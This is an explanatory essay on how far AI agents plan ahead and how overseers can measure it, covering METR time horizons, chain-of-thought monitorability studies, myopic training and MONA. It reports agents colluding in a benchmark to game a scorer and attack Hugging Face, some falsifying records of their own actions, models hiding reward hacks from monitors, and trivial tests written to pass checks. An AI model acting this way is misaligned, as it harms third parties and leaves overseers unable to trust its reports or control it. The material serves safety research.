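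The to-do file has a written horizon of six items, but the agent may have remembered them rather than worked them out, since adding a column to a database is a common programming task with a usual order of steps. The file would be better evidence of a long decision horizon if the agent had departed from that order because of something near the end of the list.

The agent also didn't foresee the problem with the sales report, and discovered it when a test failed. As with free cancellation in the trip example, replanning can replace foresight only while mistakes are easy to undo. If the agent had made the change on the live shop and customers had bought goods at the wrong price, adding a seventh item to the file wouldn't have helped. An agent's decision horizon therefore matters most just before it does something irreversible.

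Once the summary has replaced the earlier text, no later forward pass can read what it left out. In a standard transformer, a plan made before that point can then affect later work only through the summary, the files, messages to other agents, and changes the agent has already made, unless the agent works the plan out again. An overseer with little time can therefore learn a lot by reading those. But a summary that includes "sales report fixed" may omit that the subagent fixed it by deleting a test, and a plan could remain somewhere the overseer doesn't think to look, such as a code comment.

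The token budget ought to shape the plan as well. With 20 tool calls left, a sensible agent would make sure the checkout worked and leave the sales report alone, while with 200 it could do both. Testers can check for this by setting the same task with different stated budgets and comparing the agent's first few actions. If the agent starts the same way each time and merely stops when the smaller budget runs out, the budget has limited its progress without affecting its plan. That could leave the shop with half its prices converted. (Whether an agent can forecast how many tokens it will need is a separate question.)

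### What METR's task horizon measures

The best-known measurements of agents on long work are METR's task horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, which METR estimates in three stages:

1. People with relevant expertise attempt the tasks, and METR records how long they take.
2. The AI agent attempts each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.
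3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.

The curve is a logistic one, which we can write as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human time, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Take an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour and a $\beta$ of 0.8. It completes about a quarter of four-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon is only 11 minutes. A one-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent can be relied on for an hour's work, or that it runs for an hour.

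METR (2026) reported in January that the 50% horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, though a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

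METR published a further update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report. One task was to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So a model can have a long time horizon on software tasks with a clear test of success and still do badly on tasks where success depends on judgement.

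The horizon values depend heavily on the human times. METR averages the times of only the successful human attempts at each task. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that counting the failures raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

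The time a task takes a human is also an uneven guide to how hard it is for an AI system. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 systems without assuming a straight-line relationship. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for AI systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

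Agents' horizons look shorter on real work than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks overstate what agents can do because they favour clear-cut tasks that a program can score. OpenAI's figures fit that view, but they use estimated human times and a different mix of work, so we can't compare the horizons directly. Even within OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users.

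### Longer tasks without longer plans

None of these figures measures how far ahead an agent plans. Even a short-sighted agent may finish a long task, as in the trip example, and an agent can lengthen its task horizon just by making fewer mistakes.

Suppose a task has $n$ steps, the agent gets each one right with probability $p$, errors are independent, and any error ruins the task. The agent succeeds with probability $p^n$, so the length at which it succeeds half the time is

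$$n_{50} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

| Success per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising an agent's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% barely changes its score on a test of single steps, but it makes the task horizon ten times longer. The agent's decision horizon could be one step both before and after the improvement.

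Recovering from mistakes has the same effect. If an agent gets 99% of steps right and repairs nine out of ten of its errors, only one step in a thousand leaves a lasting error, so it can manage 693 steps instead of 69. The failed test in the web shop led to such a repair.

METR's explanation of the trend fits this arithmetic. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, combined with better logical reasoning and tool use. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observes that agents often seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills needed for single steps. Better reasoning may well include better planning, but we can't tell how much from the task horizon.

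The formula assumes that an agent is as reliable at step 500 as at step 5. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named words turn by turn for the model to look up and add to a running total, so the model didn't need to plan. Larger models kept the total right for many more turns than smaller ones, even when both were nearly perfect on a single turn. But accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when the earlier text contained mistakes. Using a larger model didn't fix this, but letting the model reason before answering did.

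An agent's early error can therefore spoil the work that depends on it and make further errors more likely. A fresh summary or a new subagent may help for that reason, as long as it doesn't carry the error over.

### How a model's own text can shift its plan

Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, propose that a model's own text can also improve its plan. They try to explain why probes of activations find signs of only the next few tokens, when in theory training a model to predict the next token also trains it to take whole continuations into account. Their explanation is that the model's plan keeps changing as it writes, so early activations are a poor guide to later text.

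They describe the plan as a probability for each possible response $s$, given the text so far, $I$:

$$P(s \mid I) \propto P(I \mid s)\,P(s)$$

The prior, $P(s)$, is how likely the response $s$ is for this general kind of task. The likelihood, $P(I \mid s)$, is how well the text so far, $I$, fits that response. Yan and colleagues suggest that text written by people is slightly unfamiliar to a model, so it fits many responses about equally well and the prior dominates. As the model adds its own, more familiar text, the likelihood matters more.

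A model could begin badly and then correct itself without any fault in its ability to plan. In an invented example, a model has two possible responses, a stock answer with a prior probability of 80% and one that suits the request with a prior of 20%. If the user's prompt favours the suitable answer by only two to one, that answer's probability rises to 33%, and the model starts with the stock answer. If the text later favours the suitable answer by twenty to one, its probability rises to 83%, and the model switches to it.

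In the first experiment, two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, guessed the heights of 60 random British adults, one after another. The researchers ran this 69 times with different starting heights and tried to predict later guesses from the models' activations. As in earlier studies, the predictions were much worse for guesses further ahead. But predictions a fixed eight tokens ahead, or about three guesses, improved as the list grew. Late in the list, the activations accounted for almost 80% of the variation in Llama's guesses and nearly all of it in Qwen's.

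Yan and colleagues interpret this as a plan becoming stable. The counting problem from the study of probes could equally explain it. They asked the models for independent guesses, but the models always wrote their most probable next token, which can lead to a repeating, easily predicted pattern. The researchers also fitted each prediction formula to 69 examples with thousands of activation values each, and they describe no test on lists left out of the fit.

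The second experiment used a task with a right answer. The models saw 64 random numbers drawn around a hidden average and had to continue the list. The researchers then showed each model only the 64 numbers it had just written and asked it to continue again. If people's text misleads a model at the start, the first number of the second continuation should be closer to the true average than the first number of the first continuation.

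| True average | Llama's first number after real samples | Llama's first number after its own samples |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 43.7 | 49.2 |
| 30 | 29.4 | 33.7 |
| 10 | −1.9 | 9.4 |
| 0 | −9.6 | −2.7 |
| −10 | −14.5 | −14.3 |
| −30 | −31.8 | −34.3 |
| −50 | −47.7 | −49.8 |

Llama's first number improved a great deal when the true average was 50, 10 or 0, but got worse at 30 and −30. Qwen was less biased to begin with, and none of its differences between the two conditions was statistically significant. Both models drifted back towards the true average as they continued after the real samples, which the account predicts, but the evidence that their own text caused this correction is mixed.

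Yan and colleagues say they don't know whether ordinary prose behaves like lists of numbers. Much of what an agent reads is also material it didn't write, such as test results, web pages and files. If the account is right, each of these could unsettle the agent's plan again. An overseer would have to keep checking the plan throughout a long task, because a reading taken at the start would soon be out of date.

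### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI systems can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research investigate. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) analysed more than 70,000 messages and files, along with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought.

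Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of unintended faults in the test. They tried to get the automated scorer to pass them anyway. Within hours of setting up a message board, they had a way to produce the expected answers. But they concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that the scorer would also check how they had obtained those answers, so they spent days looking for ways around that check. As the investigators understand it, OpenAI had never switched on such a check. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work, and the investigators think its main purpose was to learn how the scorer worked.

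The messages show the agents becoming more organised over time. On the first evening, 8 July, they mostly asked each other questions and made requests. About ten hours after the board began, a second agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder, who gave it a dossier of the research so far. The newcomer divided the problem into several approaches and assigned other agents to them. "We can coordinate broad coalition, but too many duplicate efforts," it reasoned. By 10 July, most messages were about those approaches, and by the afternoon of 11 July nearly every agent then active on the board had joined the attack.

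While it was active, the newcomer sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board, and the agents that received them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received work that traced back to the newcomer. The agents also adopted shared signals, such as HOLD, VETO and STOP. The board served the group much as a to-do file serves a single agent, so no agent had to hold the whole plan, and work could continue after one agent's run ended.

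Wijk and colleagues found that some agents took part in experiments that could make them fail their own task, to gain information for the group. This is the clearest sign in the record that later consequences influenced what agents did, because an agent that cared only about its own next result would have refused. But some of these agents already expected the scorer to disqualify them, so they risked little by taking part, and others may only have been carrying out an assignment. The record therefore shows that a strategy lasted several days, but not how far ahead any one agent planned.

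The agents' goal horizon seems to have been short. They wanted to pass a test that would end within days, and that goal led them to mount a large, coordinated attack on an outside company. An overseer who worries only about agents with long-term goals would have missed the attack. The agents were also wrong about the scorer, so looking further ahead only led them to spend more effort on an obstacle that didn't exist, which illustrates Jiang and colleagues' point about planning with an inaccurate model.

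A small fraction of the agents' messages never reached the investigators. The investigators also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The transcripts cover only agents that used the board, which leaves out most of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had falsified the record of some of their own actions, though only on a small scale. An overseer relying only on the action log would have been misled there. The investigators also don't know why so many agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July.

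Nobody has shown what in the models' training led to this. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to check whether particular reinforcement learning runs encouraged the behaviour, which could take weeks or months to establish. One of the models involved was an unreleased model that OpenAI calls highly persistent. If training rewarded models for persisting with tasks that looked impossible, some of the apparent long-range strategy in the transcripts could be a learned habit of trying another approach when one fails.

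## How reliable an agent's account of its own plan is

The investigators of the Hugging Face incident relied heavily on what the agents had written, but some of them had falsified parts of the record. An agent can give an overseer three accounts of its plan: a statement before it acts, a chain of thought written while it decides, and answers to questions afterwards, such as "How far ahead did you look?"

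The trip agent might give three accounts of its plan that don't match. Before starting, it promises to keep the whole trip under €900. While choosing the first flight, it writes a chain of thought that compares the Friday and Saturday fares and never mentions Vienna. Afterwards, it claims to have considered all seven bookings. Its written horizon for that choice was still one, and none of the three accounts is enough to establish its decision horizon.

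Researchers have tested chains of thought far more than the other two. Nobody appears to have published a study that compares a language-model agent's report of how many steps ahead it looked with a measured horizon. In the closest tests, models predict their own costs or report on their own activations.

### Forecasts before acting

A stated plan is hard to test because the agent can read it later. If the trip agent writes "take the Saturday flight" and then takes it, it may be following its own written instruction. Testers could check whether the agent already had the plan when it wrote the statement by deleting the statement before the purchase and seeing whether the agent still chose Saturday.

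Forecasts of token use are easier to check. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) asked leading models to predict how many tokens they would use to fix bugs in real software. The correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39, so the forecasts accounted for no more than about 15% of the variation in actual use. The models consistently underestimated how many tokens they would need.

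Some of this error comes from random variation between runs rather than poor self-knowledge. Two runs on the same task could differ in token use by a factor of 30, so even a forecast that matched the agent's average would often be far off. But random variation doesn't explain why the forecasts were consistently low. A developer who sets the token budget from such a forecast will often cut the agent off partway through the task.

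A good forecast of a task's cost wouldn't prove that an agent had a plan either, because the size of the task may be enough to predict the cost. The same may be true of the probes that predicted reasoning length.

### Answers after the fact

A model can describe a method that it didn't use. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, and it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. But its activations showed that one set of features estimated the total while another worked out the last digit, and the model combined the two. It had probably learned the explanation from people's descriptions of arithmetic. Similarly, an agent asked how far ahead it looked could describe how a careful human travel agent plans instead of how it planned itself.

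Models have some access to their own activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, added the activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, to a model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought. At the layer and strength that worked best, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. It almost never reported an injection when there was none.

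Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more closely on plans. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model normally called it an accident. When he had also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that word, the model often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. The model therefore seems to use its earlier activations to judge what it intended, but the reason it gives can still be false.

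These experiments test whether a model can detect one concept that a researcher has inserted. Reporting a planning horizon would be harder, because the model would have to identify which later steps had affected its choice.

Testers could measure an agent's decision horizon by changing distant payoffs, as in the behavioural tests described earlier, and then ask the agent how far ahead it had looked. They should ask the same question of another model that has read the transcript but didn't make the choice. If the second model's estimates are just as accurate, the agent's answer gives an overseer no information beyond what is in the transcript.

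### What a chain of thought leaves out

Researchers can test whether a chain of thought mentions what influenced an answer by adding an influence themselves. In April 2025, Anthropic gave two models test questions with hints about the answer, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026). When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

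In a second experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often constructed false justifications for these answers instead of saying they had used the hints. This is worse than only failing to mention the hint, because a reader who finds a complete argument has less reason to look for another cause.

In a reply published at the ACL conference in July 2026, Zaman and Srivastava showed that a hint can shape a model's written steps even if the model never mentions it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness.

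Suppose a hint points to answer B, and the model then writes three arguments for B that it wouldn't have written without the hint. If those arguments lead it to choose B, the chain of thought is part of how it reached the answer. Zaman and Srivastava are right that calling such a chain unfaithful is too simple. But the overseer still can't learn about the hint from the chain, and might have acted differently had they known about it.

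The same distinction matters for planning horizons. The Vienna surcharge could lead the trip agent to write about the better weather on Saturday and then buy the Saturday ticket. If researchers deleted the remark about the weather and the agent switched to Friday, they would show that the written reasoning affected the choice. They would still underestimate how far ahead the agent had looked, because the surcharge influenced the choice without appearing in the text.

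The four-in-a-row models had the opposite problem, since their written lookahead hardly affected their moves. An overseer therefore can't correct an agent's account of its plan by always adding or subtracting the same number of steps.

The figures of 25% and 39% probably overstate how much a model could leave out of a long plan. A model can use a hint without working anything out, so it doesn't need to mention the hint, but it has to write down part of any calculation that exceeds its latent horizon.

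### How researchers measure monitorability

OpenAI defines monitorability in terms of particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. An overseer may therefore be able to tell from the trip agent's chain of thought whether it is about to overspend, but not whether it considered Vienna. A single monitorability score can hide this difference.

Testers can measure monitorability by choosing a property they can establish without the chain of thought and checking whether a monitor detects it. For example, they can run extra tests to find out whether a program works, then ask a monitor to judge from the reasoning whether the model cheated. They need to count false alarms as well as missed cases, because a monitor could avoid missing any cases by flagging every response.

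This works well for an overspend, which shows up in the receipts. It works less well for a strategy, because testers often have to rely on rules of thumb to decide whether an agent was pursuing one. If the labels they assign this way are wrong, the monitorability score will be wrong too. To label a decision horizon, testers would have to run an experiment that changes a distant consequence.

Another method is to rate the text itself. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), Anwar, Bakker and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna give each chain of thought two scores from 0 to 4. Coverage is how completely the chain contains the reasoning needed to reach the output, and legibility is how well a person can follow it without help. The overall score is the geometric mean:

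$$\text{monitorability} = \sqrt{\text{coverage} \times \text{legibility}}$$

A complete chain that nobody can read scores 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 2. But a model could write a complete and clear argument for a choice it had already made for other reasons, and this method would give that argument full marks, because the rating measures whether the text could justify the output, not whether the text produced it.

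UK AISI is cautious about all such evidence. Its December 2026 primer describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood. *Loss of Oversight* (2026), its May report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, had warned that some of the most useful techniques could degrade. That report drew on 25 interviews with experts from AI companies, government, universities and non-profit organisations. UK AISI has since tracked the properties that monitoring depends on in its tests of unreleased models, and Taylor and colleagues found that some of these properties were weakening faster than they had expected.

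OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports significantly lower monitorability for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol "across most output token lengths". A model that writes less gives a monitor less to read, but shorter output can't fully explain the fall because Astra scored lower at most lengths.

Models can also alter their written reasoning when they think someone is observing them. In a November study that Exame describes, OpenAI measured how often six models wrote that they might be in a test. The rate ranged by model from 57 to 83.7% of attempts at one test, compared with 4.6 to 23.5% of the sessions OpenAI examined from real use of Codex, its coding agent. These written suspicions make test results a less certain guide to ordinary use, though they don't show that a model changed its behaviour.

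### A monitor that did worse with more to read

In one test by UK AISI, a monitor caught much less when it could see an agent's reasoning as well as its actions, the opposite of what we'd expect. GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of GPT-6 Astra at work in a security simulation. It failed to flag 19% of the records that contained a violation when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought.

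Exame reports these figures from an OpenAI system card, which doesn't give the number of records or explain why the monitor got worse. If both percentages come from the same set of records, the set must have contained at least 37. In a set of 37, misses would have risen from 7 to 19. A difference that large is unlikely to be chance, though it could depend on a few unusual scenarios.

The agent's reasoning may have given the monitor a plausible excuse for each violation. The extra text may also have drawn its attention away from the action that mattered. UK AISI suggests that models from the same family may have the same blind spots. Shared blind spots alone can't explain the result, because the same monitor did much better without the reasoning. They would have to involve the reasoning text itself, for instance if the monitor found arguments by a closely related model especially convincing.

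Running the test with another company's model as the monitor would help settle this. But OpenAI temporarily asked UK AISI to process full chains of thought only with OpenAI's models. UK AISI objects that this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

Exame's account also gives no false-alarm rates. If the monitor flagged far fewer records without violations once it could see the reasoning, it may have become less likely to flag any record without getting worse at telling violations from ordinary behaviour. A developer could partly fix that by lowering the monitor's threshold.

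UK AISI's test doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra was trying to mislead anyone, or that reading a chain of thought usually makes monitoring worse. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that it helps, and Exame mentions other tests in which the reasoning exposed problems that the actions alone did not. One sensible response is to run two monitors, one with the reasoning and one without, and investigate whenever either raises an alarm, though this produces more false alarms. In UK AISI's test, the pair would have caught at least the 81% that the monitor caught from actions alone.

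### Training models to write informative reasoning

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers can improve monitorability even when no one is aiming for it. The gains were negligible when the training tasks were too hard, and models were consistently less monitorable on harder test tasks. This is discouraging for overseers of long-horizon agents, whose tasks tend to be hard.

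When monitorability was higher, the model often attended less to its chain of thought while producing the answer. The chain and the answer may both have drawn directly on the prompt. If so, an overseer could predict the answer from the chain even if the chain had not produced it. Attention is only weak evidence for this explanation.

Training can also make a chain of thought less informative. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon on a small experimental run that put training pressure directly on the reasoning text. Google looked for reward hacks, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. The share of cases in which the model didn't mention the hack rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run. Signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with hacking fell by 61%, so an overseer who only counted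 those words would have concluded that hacking was declining. In a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden from the training process, the model mentioned hacks about as often throughout.

In October 2026, Anwar and colleagues proposed an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the output that follows it. It uses no monitor, so there is no particular monitor for the model to learn to evade. For each prompt, the model writes $n$ chains of thought, each followed by an output. Chain number $i$ earns

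$$r_i = \frac{1}{\ell_i}\,\log\frac{p_i}{\bar p_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the model's probability of chain $i$'s own output after reading that chain, $\bar p_i$ is the average probability it gives the same output after reading each of the $n$ chains, and $\ell_i$ is the output's length in tokens. Suppose the trip agent writes two chains, and it would choose Saturday 90% of the time after the first and 10% of the time after the second. If it chooses Saturday after the first chain, that chain's reward is $\log(0.9/0.5) \approx 0.59$, treating "Saturday" as one token. If the probability were 50% after both chains, the reward would be zero, because reading the chain wouldn't help predict the choice.

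Anwar and colleagues concentrate the training on the least informative chains, so that a model can't raise its average by improving chains that were already good. They also penalise the model for changing which outputs follow a given chain. Without that penalty, it could make its chains more informative by giving ordinary words a private meaning.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) explains why this approach might help with problems that nobody has thought of yet. Let $O$ be the output, $Z$ the chain of thought, $X$ the prompt and $Y$ some property of the output, such as whether it breaks the budget. Then the information that the chain carries about the output has two parts:

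$$I(O;Z \mid X) = I(Y;Z \mid X) + I(O;Z \mid X,Y)$$

The information a chain carries about the output consists of information about the property being monitored and information about everything else. If training only adds information, a monitor's prospects can't get worse for any property and must improve for at least one. In practice, training might add information about everything else at the expense of information about the property. The paper notes that nothing guarantees this won't happen, but it found that more informative chains generally went with more accurate monitors. Even when the information is there, a monitor may fail to extract it or may use it badly.

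In their first test, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter chains of thought. Its monitorability score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new training recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the token savings. It recovered 42% of the loss on a broader set of questions and 24% on competition mathematics. The paper's abstract describes the method as recovering "most or all" of the lost monitorability, which is generous for this test. The changes are also small, since the 56% recovery is less than a fifth of a point.

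The second test began with a small model that cheated on programming tasks and concealed this from a monitor that read only its chain of thought. The model wrote programs that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones.

| Training | Programs that cheated | Programs that worked | Cheating the monitor caught | Other programs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new stage | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
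| Reward for informative chains only | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Reward plus penalty | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

With the penalty, nearly half the programs worked and false alarms stayed rare. Roughly two-thirds of the programs written without it neither cheated nor worked, so the model had apparently lost much of its ability to pass even the visible tests.

Undetected cheating fell from about 85% of programs to about 17%, mostly because the model cheated less. The monitor still missed nearly two-thirds of the remaining cheating. Anwar and colleagues distinguish revelation, in which a model exposes a strategy it keeps using, from replacement, in which it switches to a different strategy. Their training can cause either. Replacement is a good outcome here, but an overseer can learn little from the new behaviour about the model's earlier plans.

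The researchers also tried the method on models whose reasoning hadn't been degraded. Monitors and probes became better at predicting unsafe responses, and the chain of thought had more influence on the final answer. The second result would be especially useful for measuring planning horizons, because editing a written plan is informative only if the model uses the plan. After accounting for length, the researchers found that the training didn't meaningfully increase the models' ability to control what they wrote on the science questions.

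The method doesn't directly reward an agent for writing down how far ahead it looked. "I'll take Saturday because Vienna is expensive on Friday" and "I'll take Saturday because the weather is better" can predict the purchase equally well, so they can earn the same reward. The information argument doesn't apply here either, because a decision horizon isn't a property of one output. To reward honest accounts of planning, training would have to compare the agent's choices across different versions of a trip. For example, it could change the surcharge and reward the agent for mentioning Vienna only when the change affects its choice. That would require labelled examples, which Anwar and colleagues designed their method to avoid.

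## Training agents to plan over short horizons

An agent's choices, activations and self-reports can't rule out that it plans further ahead than it appears to. A developer can avoid some of this uncertainty by training the agent so that it has no reason to pursue distant outcomes. To do this, the developer shortens the optimisation horizon, which is the number of steps, including the current one, whose rewards count when an action is evaluated in training. The optimisation horizon describes the training process, so it isn't one of the five horizons. The developer hopes that a short optimisation horizon will produce a short goal horizon.

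### Why a myopic agent might be safer

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger defines deceptive alignment as a model looking aligned in training because it is trying to look aligned, as a means to something else. Such a model behaves well now to get something later, perhaps once nobody is checking. A myopic model, which cares only about its current step, has no reason to pretend for the sake of a later gain. Hubinger has therefore suggested that developers check for myopia throughout training. This may be easier than checking for deception, which a deceptive model would try to hide.

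*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) compares models whose goals end with a training episode to models whose goals extend beyond it. An episode is usually a natural unit, such as one game or one trip booked for a traveller. Carlsmith focuses on the "incentivized episode", the period over which training directly pressures the model to get results. This can be longer than the developer intends. If training gives a travel-booking agent credit for its work in January when the same traveller books again in December, the incentivized episode lasts nearly a year.

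An agent whose only goal is reward within the episode gains nothing from a later takeover. According to Carlsmith, it also has no reason to underperform deliberately on a task that overseers can check, since that would only lower its reward. Capability tests would then give more credible upper bounds on what the agent can do. But these benefits shrink as episodes get longer. In a month-long episode, an agent might fake good behaviour for weeks if people would otherwise shut it down. Carlsmith also warns developers about editing rewards after an episode ends. A model might come to care that nobody ever changes its recorded score, which would give it a reason to hold on to power indefinitely.

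Training may not keep a model's goals within the episode. A model that wants good trips and one that wants good trips only until the episode ends will make the same bookings in training, so training could produce either. A goal beyond the episode might even raise a model's reward, by giving it a reason to do well in training so that it isn't changed. One reply is that a myopic model's goals would have to reach past the end of training to have this effect, so extending them slightly would not raise its reward and training would not reinforce the change. This reply is less convincing for a model that already plans over months, and Carlsmith thinks that long episodes and deliberate training on long-horizon tasks both affect how likely a model is to develop goals beyond the episode.

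### The case for a ban

Cohen and colleagues apply similar reasoning to long-term planning agents in general. An agent working towards a distant reward does worse if people correct it or switch it off, so it gains by deceiving them when it can. Since tests may not reveal the deception, Cohen and colleagues want mandatory reporting and strict controls on the resources needed to build such agents, in addition to the ban they propose.

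A regulator would have to decide which agents the ban covers. The length of the tasks an agent completes is a poor guide, since a short-sighted agent can finish a long task, and nobody can infer an agent's goals from its choices. In *Position*, Osogami (2025) proposes regulating agents by the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously, which a regulator can at least observe. The ban and Osogami's proposal could treat the agents that attacked Hugging Face differently, since they seem to have had short-term goals but worked autonomously for days.

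### How MONA works

A regulator could also look at how a developer trained an agent. The main experiments on training for short horizons come from Google DeepMind, where Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, introduced a method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It targets multi-step reward hacks, which take two or more steps that work only together. Training goes as follows:

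1. The agent attempts a task, and the developer records each action.
2. The environment gives each action an immediate reward, which is often zero until the task is finished.
3. An overseer scores how useful each action seems for the rest of the task, without seeing what it led to.
4. The developer cuts the record into single steps and trains the model on each step separately, so that no later reward affects an earlier action.

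Let $r_t = r^I_t + r^A_t$ be the total reward at step $t$, where $r^I_t$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_t$ is the overseer's approval. The two methods train the agent to choose the action $a_t$ that maximises

$$\text{Ordinary reinforcement learning:}\quad r_t + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=t+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-t}\, r_j\right]$$

$$\text{MONA:}\quad r_t$$

Here $T$ is the last step and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. MONA drops the sum over later steps, so any foresight has to come from the overseer.

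Suppose the trip agent needs its booking confirmations. It can ask the traveller to forward them, or ask for permanent access to the traveller's mailbox. With access, it could later delete the bank's overspending alert, which would lead the traveller to rate the trip higher. The overseer doesn't foresee this, but scores the request for access a little lower because permanent access seems unnecessary. The numbers are invented, and $\gamma$ is 1.

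| First action | Approval at step one | Traveller's rating at step two | Ordinary total | MONA's reward for the first action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for forwarded confirmations | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | **0.8** |
| Ask for permanent mailbox access | 0.6 | 1.0 | **1.6** | 0.6 |

Ordinary training favours mailbox access because of the rating that follows. MONA favours forwarding, even though the overseer did not suspect a plot. But if the overseer had scored both requests at 0.8, MONA would have favoured neither, and the model's existing tendencies would have determined the choice. An agent that already had access would also learn to delete the alert under MONA, because the deletion earns its reward within a single step.

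Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this using a diagram of which events affect which rewards. An agent trained the ordinary way has an incentive to control every later situation and reward. An agent trained with MONA has incentives only within the current step, though it still has an incentive to influence the overseer's opinion of its current action.

### Three experiments

The experiments test whether agents learn to cheat over several steps, not how far ahead they plan. In each experiment, the ordinary agent and the MONA agent received the same rewards.

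In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A second model scored the tests for correctness but not for thoroughness. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote one trivial test ten times. Asked for a program to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, MONA agents earned less training reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

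Filan (2025) asked David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, why the MONA agent hadn't written trivial tests as well, since they were correct and easy to write. Lindner thought the main reason was probably that the scoring model gave slightly higher scores to thorough tests, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The researchers didn't try a scorer without this bias. So MONA may well need an overseer that rates the first step of a cheat slightly below honest work, though the overseer needn't recognise the cheat.

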